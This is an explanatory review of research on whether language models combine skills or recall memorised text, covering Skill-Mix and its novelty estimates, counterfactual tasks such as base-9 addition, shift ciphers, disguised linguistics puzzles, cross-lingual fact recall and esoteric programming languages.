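The first version was four sentences long, and GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check it. Yu and colleagues also tried some four-skill questions themselves and took more than seven minutes per question on average.

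Another language model grades each answer out of k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. An answer about sewing that began "If needles were the keys to crafting melodies" got no point for modus ponens, because it made an if-then statement but did not assert the "if" part and conclude the "then" part.

The main score is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the model's three answers earns full marks. The grader marks each answer three times and decides each point by majority vote.

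### GPT-4's scores in 2023

Yu and colleagues scored GPT-4 in three ways, each time with GPT-4 as the grader. The two stricter methods give no point for a skill that the answer names. The strictest also leaves out the 17 skills that each appear in at least 5% of passages from RedPajama, an open training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

| Full marks for GPT-4 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
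|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skills | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| All skills, no point for a named skill | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| No common skills, no point for a named skill | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The last two rows differ only in whether common skills were included. Leaving them out made little difference with up to four skills, but it halved the score at five and cut it by more than half at six.

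All other models scored much lower. With all skills and the lenient marking, GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 53% at two skills to 8% at four. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of Meta's open LLaMA-2 models, scored 28% at two skills and 2% at three. Falcon-180B, which ranked above LLaMA-2-70B on a popular public leaderboard, got no full marks at three. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers of several such models had trained them for the leaderboard.

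These scores are from 2023 and don't show what current models can do. Published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Recent work has used the test for other purposes. For example, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used Skill-Mix's ten public skills, with GPT-5 as the grader, to check whether a Llama model with three billion parameters had learned two skills it had been bad at.

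Skill-Mix grew out of a theory about why larger models can do more. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, picture a corpus as a network that links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it, and assume that each text's skills are a random selection. A model is competent at a skill if it predicts most of the linked texts well. Earlier experiments had established "scaling laws", which describe how prediction error falls as models and corpora grow. As the badly predicted texts become fewer, fewer skills, or groups of skills, can be linked mainly to such texts. The theory implies that a model scaled up tenfold can handle twice as many skills at once, equally well. Since the number of groups grows much faster than any corpus, this competence must extend to groups that never appeared in training. The theory doesn't specify what it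 means to combine skills, and the skills in real texts may not be a random selection, though the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, calls its assumptions "not crazy by any means".

### Counting the passages that could have been copied

Drawing questions at random doesn't make them new. A corpus with billions of sentences could easily contain a suitable passage for each of the 505,000 two-skill questions. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many passages would fit a typical combination by chance. They used RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. The estimate needs three numbers:

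- s, the average share of passages that show a given skill
- t, the average share of passages that are on a given topic
- L, the number of sentences in the corpus, and so the number of places where a passage can start

To estimate s and t, Yu and colleagues drew three-sentence passages at random and asked GPT-4 whether each one showed a particular skill or was on a particular topic. After leaving out the common skills, they put s at no more than 0.0144 and t at no more than 0.0022, each with at least 95% confidence. They put L at no more than 50 billion.

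If skills and topics occur independently of one another, a random passage has a probability of sᵏ × t of showing k given skills and being on a given topic. The expected number of suitable passages per combination is then at most

sᵏ × t × L.

The formula treats all skills as equally common, although they aren't. If skills occur independently, this simplification can only make the estimate too high. For example, two skills with frequencies of 0.01 and 0.02 occur together less often than two skills that both have a frequency of 0.015.

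Yu and colleagues give the results for five and six skills. The same formula supplies the rest of this table.

| Skills | Passages per combination, at most | GPT-4's full marks, strictest version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

When questions combine up to four skills, the corpus could contain several passages that fit each question, so GPT-4 could succeed by copying. With five skills, the corpus can't contain that many. Out of 1,000 five-skill combinations, GPT-4 would get full marks on about 120, while the corpus would contain at most about 70 passages that fit any of the 1,000. Even if each passage fit a different combination and GPT-4 copied all 70, the other 50 successes, about 42% of the total, would still be new.

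More than a third of the successes must be new if the success rate is greater than 1.5 × sᵏ × t × L. For five skills, GPT-4's success rate is 0.12 and the threshold is about 0.10, so it just passes. For six skills, its success rate is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.0015, so nearly all of the successes must be new. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 goes beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour, a phrase from a wider dispute about whether language models merely recombine text they have seen.

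The result for five skills has almost no margin for error. Yu and colleagues seem to have obtained the 12% by taking their original 100 questions and dropping any that included a common skill. That would leave about 39 questions and about five successes, so the true rate could easily be half as high. The formula also raises s to the fifth power, so if the true value of s were 10% higher, the limit would rise by 61% and GPT-4 would no longer pass. The six-skill result is probably based on about three successes, but its margin is so wide that one success would be enough to pass.

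In the table, GPT-4's score drops most sharply, from 48% to 12%, where the expected number of passages falls below one. This could be a sign of memorisation, since copying would produce the same pattern. But the score counts only answers that earn full marks. On a measure that gives partial credit for skills, GPT-4 scored 85% at four skills and 79% at five, so it typically missed about one skill. That fits better with the task getting harder than with GPT-4 running out of memorised answers.

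### Changing the assumptions

The figures depend on the size of the corpus, the length of the passages and how independent the skills are. The following calculations, which are not in the paper, vary each in turn.

Suppose GPT-4's training corpus was 30 times the size of RedPajama, or 36 trillion tokens. The expected number of passages per combination rises to about 2 for five skills and 0.03 for six. Only the six-skill result still supports the conclusion, since 0.08 is greater than 1.5 × 0.03. The five-skill result supports it only if the corpus has no more than about 1.4 trillion tokens; the limit for the six-skill result is about 65 trillion. Arora (2023), in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a talk about the test, presented the five-skill result on the assumption that the training data was "about 10 trillion". With the paper's frequencies, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens gives a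 limit of 0.57, well above GPT-4's success rate of 0.12.

Yu and colleagues measured skill frequencies in passages of three sentences, but an answer may have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6, which leaves more room for skills. If the frequency of each skill rises in proportion to length, the limits become about 0.29 at k = 5 and 0.02 at k = 6, so again only the six-skill result holds. If the corpus is also 30 times larger, the six-skill limit is about 0.6, and neither result holds.

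The weakest assumption is that skills appear independently of one another. Yu and colleagues checked this only for pairs of skills, because checking larger groups takes too much computation. But some kinds of writing, such as satire, debate or a textbook on fallacies, probably show these skills much more often than others. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is of this kind and shows each skill with a probability of 0.1, while the other passages show each skill slightly less often than before, so the average stays at 0.0144.

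| | Independent skills | One skill-rich passage in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a given pair of skills | 0.000207 | 0.000215 |
| Passages per five-skill combination | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Passages per six-skill combination | 0.001 | 0.11 |

Pairs become only about 4% more frequent, which a check on pairs could easily miss, but the expected number of passages rises 17-fold for five skills and more than 100-fold for six. GPT-4's success rates of 0.12 and 0.08 are now below the limits, so neither conclusion holds.

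This happens because rare, skill-rich passages count for more as k grows. An ordinary passage has about a nine-in-a-trillion chance of showing six given skills. A skill-rich passage has a one-in-a-million chance, about 100,000 times higher, which more than makes up for how rare such passages are.

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and each of these passages would have to use about eight of the 84 uncommon skills in just three sentences. If only one passage in 10,000 were like this, the limits would be about 0.18 and 0.012, and the six-skill result would hold.

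When the success rate falls below the limit, the proof fails, but GPT-4's answers may still be new. A limit of 0.11 means that at most 11% of six-skill combinations occur in the corpus. If GPT-4's successes were spread evenly over all combinations, about nine in ten of them would still be new. They could all be copies only if they all fell within that 11%. GPT-4 would also have to find the right passages, and because a satirical column doesn't come with a list of the six skills it shows, picking it out on request would itself take a good grasp of those skills. Searching the training data for the combinations would be a more direct check than counting.

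Even a sound count covers only complete combinations. The same formula allows up to 23,000 passages for each pair of skills on each topic, so a model could produce a new six-skill answer by joining three familiar two-skill fragments. This is still a kind of combining, but it is less demanding than fitting six separate skills together.

### Who marks the answers

All these calculations take GPT-4's success rate as given, and GPT-4 marked its own answers. Yu and colleagues also had LLaMA-2-70B mark answers to 30 questions at each level. The choice of grader made an enormous difference to some of the scores for three skills:

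| Model that wrote the answers | Full marks from GPT-4 | Full marks from LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2% | 47% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 17% |

LLaMA-2-70B graded every model leniently, especially those in its own family. It scored a smaller LLaMA-2 model well above Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from another company, although GPT-4 generally scored Mistral-7B slightly higher. Yu and colleagues noticed a similar but smaller bias in the GPT family. They consider GPT-4 the more reliable grader, based on their own spot checks.

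According to Quanta Magazine, Arora considers it fair for GPT-4 to grade its own text because it has no memory of writing it. This addresses bias from memory, but a grader could still prefer its own style. LLaMA-2-70B, for example, had no memory of its sibling's answers but may still have favoured them.

Human graders are not an easy solution, because they disagree with one another. Yu and colleagues asked five language researchers to mark the same five GPT-4 answers to four-skill questions, using 35 one-point items in total. The standard deviation among the five people averaged 0.261 points per item. GPT-4's marks differed from the human average by 0.257 points per item, and LLaMA-2-70B's by 0.268. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two models are reasonable graders compared with people.

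This exercise is weak evidence because all five answers came from GPT-4. At four skills, the two machine graders gave GPT-4 similar scores, 52% and 57%, so the exercise couldn't reveal the bias that appears when LLaMA-2 models write the answers. The human graders were also less willing to award the point for making sense, which the machines usually gave to more than 90% of answers. An answer without that point can't get full marks, so GPT-4's success rate might well have been lower with human graders.

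Models can also earn points by naming a skill instead of using it. One model, told to write a red herring about dueling, asked why a red herring is a good way to avoid questions about dueling. Giving no points for skills that an answer names cut GPT-3.5-turbo's score on three-skill prompts from 20% to 10%, and GPT-4's on five-skill prompts from 36% to 24%. The novelty calculation uses the scores from this stricter marking.

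Some of the graders' mistakes were easier to fix. LLaMA-2-70B often added up the points wrongly, so Yu and colleagues had a program do the sums. Without a definition in the prompt, the same model interpreted "complex question", the name of a fallacy in which a question hides an assumption, as any complicated question. They also found that graders gave an answer higher marks if the prompt said a professor had written it, so the prompt attributes every answer to a student.

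### Training models to combine skills

Small models failed to combine three skills in 2023, but a little training improves them considerably. In the conference version of *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 878 good answers in which GPT-4 combined two skills. The model's score at two skills rose from 5% to 31%, slightly above that of the 70-billion-parameter version, though its general ability to chat seemed to suffer. They warn that developers could train models specifically for the test, so they have published only ten of the skills and ten of the topics.

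Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) study the effect in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They split the skills by type, using 53 literary and rhetorical skills in the training combinations and holding out 48 others, such as logic and common sense. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept only the 13,957 that got full marks. Texts with a single skill covered all 101 skills, so that the models would know each one. Texts with two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical skills.

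The table gives LLaMA-2-13B's scores on combinations of the held-out skills, with GPT-4 as the grader.

| Held-out skills combined | Before training | Trained on single skills only | Trained on one, two and three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 78% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 37% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The model had practised with at most three skills at a time, and never with any combination of these particular ones, yet it improved at combining four and, marginally, five. A newer version of Mistral-7B improved more, from 1% to 26% at four skills and from 1% to 13% at five. The middle column shows the control, in which LLaMA-2-13B was trained on single skills. It learned the individual skills and the format of the test, but the training had almost no effect from three skills upwards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining.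 Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't predict this, because it assumes that a model can combine only as many skills as its training texts do.

GPT-4 had written the training texts as well as marking the answers, so the models might have learned to write in a way that GPT-4 marks highly. To check, Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, mark LLaMA-2-13B's answers on the full set of skills. Claude's marks were higher overall but also showed an improvement. At three skills, the score rose from 7% to 57%, compared with 2% to 33% when GPT-4 did the marking. The experiment is also limited because Zhao and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, and because the training and held-out skills are, in their words, "near relatives".

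*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar result on a task whose answers a program can mark exactly. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and around 40% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

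Training on a few thousand examples can raise a model's Skill-Mix score considerably, even for skills it never practised combining, so a low score doesn't mean that the model relies on memorised combinations. A high score doesn't show that the model learned to combine skills from ordinary text, because its developers may have trained it on similar exercises. Even then, its answers can still be new, just as a student who has practised writing sonnets can write a new one.

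Zhao and colleagues applied the novelty argument to their own models, leaving out common skills. For a corpus of two trillion tokens, the size reported for LLaMA-2, the limit at five skills is 11%. After about 1,000 four-skill texts were added to the training, LLaMA-2-13B scored 16% and Mistral-7B 23% on the skills they had been trained to combine, both above the limit. On the held-out skills, they scored 5% and 2%, both below it. Under Yu and colleagues' stricter rule, which multiplies the limit by 1.5, LLaMA-2-13B's 16% would also fall just short.

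The count becomes less reliable if developers follow Zhao and colleagues' suggestion to add more skill-rich text, possibly written by models, to training corpora, because such text breaks the independence assumption. Frequencies measured in RedPajama in 2023 would then be a poor guide to a newer model's corpus, and anyone repeating the argument would need to measure how often whole groups of skills occur together in that model's training data.

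## Putting a familiar problem into an unfamiliar form

Skill-Mix depends on a list of combinations so long that no corpus could cover it, and most of what people ask of a language model doesn't come from such a list. Another approach is to take a task that a model does well and ask for it in a rarer notation, in another language or under altered rules. Researchers have tried this with number systems, secret codes, obscure programming languages and letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. The content stays the same while the form or the conventions change, and the result of interest is the difference between two scores:

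gap = score on the familiar version − score on the unfamiliar version

If a model gets 90% of ordinary sums right but only 60% of the same sums written in a strange notation, the gap is 30 percentage points. General weakness at arithmetic should lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. If the two versions are equally hard and the model understands the new notation, the gap estimates how much the model's success depends on the familiar version.

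The unfamiliar version only has to be much rarer in the training data than the familiar one, which is easier to defend than a claim that it never appears. If the model has had some practice with the rare version too, the gap in performance between the two versions understates how much the model depends on having seen the common one.

Gaps are hard to interpret near the ends of the scale. A model that scores 1% on the familiar version can't lose more than one point, and if a model gets everything right on both versions, they may be too easy to reveal a difference. A gap also doesn't show whether the model has stored the answers to common sums or learned a real method of addition that works only with ordinary numbers.

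### Eleven tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this design to eleven tasks. They call the changed versions "counterfactual" because their conditions differ from those assumed in most text. In one, the knights and bishops swap starting positions in chess. Another uses an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero.

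Two-digit addition is the simplest of the eleven. Ordinary numbers are in base 10, with ten digits and columns worth one, ten, a hundred and so on. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and its columns are worth one, nine, eighty-one and so on. To add 27 and 62 in base 9:

1. In the units column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which base 9 writes as "10". Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the nines column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
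3. The carried 1 goes into the third column.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The base-9 numbers 27 and 62 are 25 and 56 in base 10, and their sum, 81, is 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9. Someone adding out of habit would write 89, which isn't a number in base 9 because there is no digit 9. A model that adds 27 and 62 as base-10 numbers and converts only the total to base 9 would get 108 instead.

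The school method of addition is the same in base 9 as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. Wu and colleagues left out sums like 23 + 14, which comes to 37 in both bases, so a model that added in base 10 would score zero on the base-9 sums. GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, but only 23.4% of the 1,000 base-9 sums. When prompted to think step by step, it scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

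#### Did the model understand the change?

A model might fail in base 9 because it failed to recognise the change of base. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each task a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, but a model still counting in base 10 would output 19.

GPT-4 answered 90% of these checks correctly. However, half of the 200 checks had the same answer in either base, because they started from a number ending in 0, and 11 follows 10 in both. A model that ignored the base would therefore score 50%. An early version of Anthropic's Claude (47.5%) and Google's PaLM-2 (53.5%) scored close to that, so their failures at base-9 addition may be failures to follow the instruction. GPT-4 must have got at least 80% of the checks that did depend on the base right, so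 misunderstanding can explain some of its errors in addition, but not a fall of 77 points.

The table shows GPT-4's scores on six of the tasks, all with step-by-step prompts.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Score, usual | Score, changed | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict a program's output | Count from 0 | Count from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
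| Judge whether chess moves are legal | Normal setup | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Place objects by compass direction | Normal directions | Directions turned by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | Normal rules | One rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Mostly true premises | False premises | 99% | 83% | 97% |

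Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability there with the pieces in different starting positions. It did better than chance on most of the other tasks, which a model that had only memorised answers could not do.

GPT-4's results in other number bases suggest that familiarity matters more than closeness to base 10. Without step-by-step prompts, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10 but much less common.

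The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues put sixteen worked base-9 sums before the question, GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The model seems to have already had most of the ability but not used it reliably when told only the base. Wu and colleagues reject a strict division between reasoning and reciting. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too, so part of what they had learned carried over.

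One objection is that these results are trivial, since any learner does better at what it has practised. Wu and colleagues reply that a learner with a general concept of addition should be able to use it in any base, much as physicists use mathematics to make predictions about universes unlike our own. That seems right as a standard for generalisation, though a demanding one.

They also point out that a model can sometimes succeed by converting the changed problem back into the familiar one. Suppose it has memorised a logic problem about dogs, and the changed version is about headphones. It could replace "headphones" with "dogs" and recall the answer without reasoning about headphones. This might be one reason scores on the logic task stayed high.

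### Common and rare ciphers

Wu and colleagues used mainly general knowledge to decide which versions were rare. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, counted examples in real text. Their clearest case is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv".

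The same method decodes all 25 possible shifts in a shift cipher, but people don't use them equally often. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the natural choice for a first example. McCoy and colleagues found that these were the three most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text. A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

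They gave GPT-4 the same 100 sentences from a news site in every shift. Each prompt stated the shift and included an example.

| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | Below 3% |

There is no obvious reason why a shift of 2 would be harder than shifts of both 1 and 3. Ciphers are therefore unusually good evidence, because they let researchers separate how complex a task is from how common it is. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used them for the same reason to study step-by-step reasoning in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*.

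GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent English. One sentence, encoded by shifting each letter 12 places, should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when decoded. GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Miscounting letters would have resulted in gibberish, so GPT-4 seems to have picked up a few clues about the sentence and filled in the rest with plausible text.

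As expected, GPT-4 did worse when the correct answer was implausible. When it decoded text with the common shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on grammatically scrambled strings of unlikely words. This matters for any test that changes a problem's form, because the change may also make the right answer a less likely piece of text. McCoy and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) with an arbitrary variant (multiply by 7/5 and add 31). Even when they chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers, GPT-4 scored 44% on the first and 0% on the second.

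Sorting provided another control. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so reversing the order made little difference when both directions were familiar.

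McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models than common ones, not that the models can't do them. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On the original tasks, the gap between common and rare versions had almost disappeared. For instance, GPT-4 had scored 76% for joining the first letters of a list of words and 3% for joining the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

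But o1-preview still depended partly on familiar versions. It generated far more text in its hidden reasoning to join the second letters than to join the first, and far more for the rarer cipher than for the common one. The gap in accuracy also came back on harder problems, as the original tests had become too easy to reveal it. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the sentences were likely, but did better on 13 when they were less likely.

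### Linguistics puzzles in disguise

A shift of 2 is rare, but a few web pages use it. Researchers can also invent a form that nobody has used. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. A typical puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate something new.

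A language model may already know the language, in which case it doesn't need to solve the puzzle. Khouja and colleagues therefore respelled the languages, replacing letters consistently throughout each puzzle. The following miniature example, which is not from their test, uses Swahili:

| Meaning | Swahili | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| I am reading | ninasoma | tutogiro |
| You are reading | unasoma | etogiro |
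| I am cooking | ninapika | tutodubo |
| You are cooking | ? | ? |

The reasoning is the same in both columns. Comparing the first two rows shows which part of the word means "I am" and which means "you are", and swapping one for the other in the third row gives "unapika" or "etodubo". A model that knows Swahili can write "unapika" without looking at the other rows, but it can't have learned "etodubo" from any Swahili text.

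The combination is therefore rare because of how the researchers built it, and they don't have to count or guess how often it appears in the corpus. Changing only the names or numbers in a problem gives weaker protection, because the result still looks much like problems the model may have seen. But respelling can make a puzzle unsolvable. If a rule depends on p and b being related sounds, a careless swap would hide the relation. Khouja and colleagues had experts design the respellings so that each puzzle could still be solved by the same reasoning.

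The test in *LingOly-TOO* has 1,203 questions, divided into 6,995 parts, and only exact answers count. The fifteen models tested, which included GPT-5, scored markedly lower when the puzzles were disguised. The paper concludes that models use shortcuts on the original puzzles.

Khouja and colleagues also tested whether the disguise makes the puzzles harder. In a randomised trial with 172 people, scores were only 5.7% lower on the disguised puzzles. Both spellings are equally foreign to people who don't know the language, so this figure is a fair estimate of how much harder the disguise alone makes the puzzles. Few of the other tests here have such a control. The trial shows that the disguised puzzles still make sense, but it can't rule out that unusual spellings cause more trouble for a language model than for a person.

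Models have since become much better at this sort of puzzle. *The IOL-AI Challenge* tested models on the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were new to them, and members of the official jury marked the answers by the rules they use for human contestants. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored at gold-medal level. This is strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar grammar, since the score is hard to explain by memory of old puzzles. But the competition didn't disguise the languages, so some knowledge of them or their relatives could have helped, and there is no score on disguised versions to show how much.

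### Facts asked in another language

The unfamiliar form can also be an ordinary language in which people rarely discuss the topic. Germans who watch dubbed films may well know that Tobias Meister usually provides Brad Pitt's voice, but hardly anyone writes about it in Hindi or Korean. A model that learned the fact from German text might fail to produce it when asked in Korean, even if its Korean is excellent.

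In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) collected 384 questions about facts of this kind in twelve languages. For each language, they looked for Wikipedia articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no equivalent in any of the other eleven. Google's Gemini wrote questions from the articles and translated them, and people checked both the questions and the translations. Annotators also added context where needed, such as specifying the Israeli version in a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor".

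The argument for rarity is indirect here, because Goldman and colleagues assume that if a topic has no Wikipedia article in a language, its speakers have written little about it elsewhere. This is plausible on average but could easily be wrong for a particular fact, and articles written since July 2023 weaken the assumption further. If a fact did appear in the second language, the models would look better at carrying knowledge between languages than they are. As a partial check, they wrote another set of questions from very popular articles that were missing in at least one of the languages, and got similar results.

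They report two scores. "Overall success" is the percentage of facts that the model gets right in both the original language and the test language. "Transfer" is the percentage of facts that it gets right in the test language, out of those it gets right in the original. Dividing overall success by transfer gives the percentage of facts that it gets right in the original language.

| Model | Known in the original language | Correct in both | Transfer |
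|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Even the best models failed on about a third of the facts they got right in the original language when the language changed. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, larger models learned more facts, but transfer between languages barely improved beyond 14 billion parameters.

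Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Correct in both languages |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| Name of the original language | 41.4% |
| Title of the original article as well | 47.4% |
| Text of the article in the original language | 94.3% |

The last row tests comprehension. Given the German text, the model could understand a Korean question and answer it in Korean, so its main difficulty was recalling the fact. The middle rows show that the model had stored some of the facts but needed a stronger cue to recall them.

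Transfer also depended heavily on the writing system. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked in Indonesian. Indonesian isn't related to German, but both use the Latin alphabet. Transfer may be easier between such languages because names keep their spelling. "Brad Pitt" and "Tobias Meister" look the same in German and Indonesian, so a model that has only learned that the two names go together could still give the right answer. Some of the successful transfers may therefore rest on memorised co-occurrence rather than language-independent knowledge.

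### Rules that contradict known facts

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the hope that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, teaches general methods. They used reinforcement learning to train two open Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a standard collection of mathematics problems. They then changed some of the test problems so that each stated a false rule and required the model to use it.

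One problem changed the order of operations. Normally multiplication comes before addition, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 14. If addition comes first, the answer is 20. Chen and colleagues marked an answer as correct only if the model followed the rule in the problem.

| Model | Standard problems | Problems with a false rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 41.2% | 33.6 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 36.0% | 28.2 points |

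In the example that Chen and colleagues describe, the model ignored the new order of operations and used the normal one. Faulty problems can't explain much of the fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the changed versions, and three doctoral students who checked 50 of them judged about 95% solvable and 93% unambiguous. But Chen and colleagues didn't run a comprehension check like Wu and colleagues', and they changed only a subset of the standard problems. Both scores also come from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether that training made them more or less flexible.

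The larger model correctly applied a false rule in about two problems out of five, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the result definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge rather than reasoning flexibly.

A false rule also differs from a rare one because the model has to set aside an answer it has already learned. It has seen many examples of the usual answer to 2 + 3 × 4, but a message coded with a shift of 2 is unusual and has no familiar wrong answer. If the model fails with a false rule, it may be unable to apply the rule, or it may give more weight to its training than to the prompt. Favouring its training isn't always a fault, because a person who states a false rule of arithmetic has usually made a mistake. Base-9 addition combines both difficulties, since base 9 is rare and "27 + 62" has a familiar base-10 answer.

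*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) comes closer to separating them. Its models read the formal rules of 35 games and had to predict the state of the game several steps later. The researchers then replaced the meaningful names in the rules with random strings, placeholders such as "term1", or dictionary words unrelated to the game. On average, scores fell only mildly. They fell least with random strings and most with dictionary words, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with their roles in the game.

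### Which gaps have closed

Few researchers seem to have repeated the 2023 tests on the leading models of 2026, so the evidence is patchy. The early gaps on simple ciphers and acronyms had largely closed by the end of 2024, and it would be surprising if a current model did poorly at adding two-digit numbers in base 9. The game study suggests that merely renaming the parts of a problem now lowers performance only a little.

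*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) found that other disguises still caused large losses. It reworded logic problems in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and found average drops of between 40.54% and 49.37% from the original scores. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were no longer the newest by then. Some of the changes also added work, such as replacing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, which the model had to turn back into numbers before it could start on the problem. The renamed games required no such decoding, which may be why the two studies found such different effects.

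The language gap could be harder to close than the others. A model that reasons at length can decode a rare cipher one letter at a time, because the prompt contains everything it needs. But to answer a question in Korean about who dubs Brad Pitt in German, the model has to recall the name from memory, and reasoning about the question won't supply it. In Goldman and colleagues' experiment, even with the right language and article named, the model answered correctly less than half the time.

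## Whether a failure shows memorisation or added difficulty

An unfamiliar form of a task can also be harder. School addition takes the same steps in base 9 as in base 10, so a gap between those scores is fair evidence that familiarity matters. Multiplying XLVII by XXXVIII is also unfamiliar, but it takes extra steps and would be hard even for someone who had used Roman numerals all their life. A model that fails at it may have relied on memory for ordinary multiplication, or it may have made a mistake in the extra steps.

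Programming languages bring out this problem well, because people have designed some of them to be as awkward as possible.

### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic textbook algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in "esoteric" languages. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in several directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from functions applied to other functions, and Shakespeare programs look like play scripts.

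Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare each language is by counting the projects tagged with it on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code. The last column gives the best result any model achieved with any style of prompt.

| Language | Tagged projects, May 2026 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
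| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

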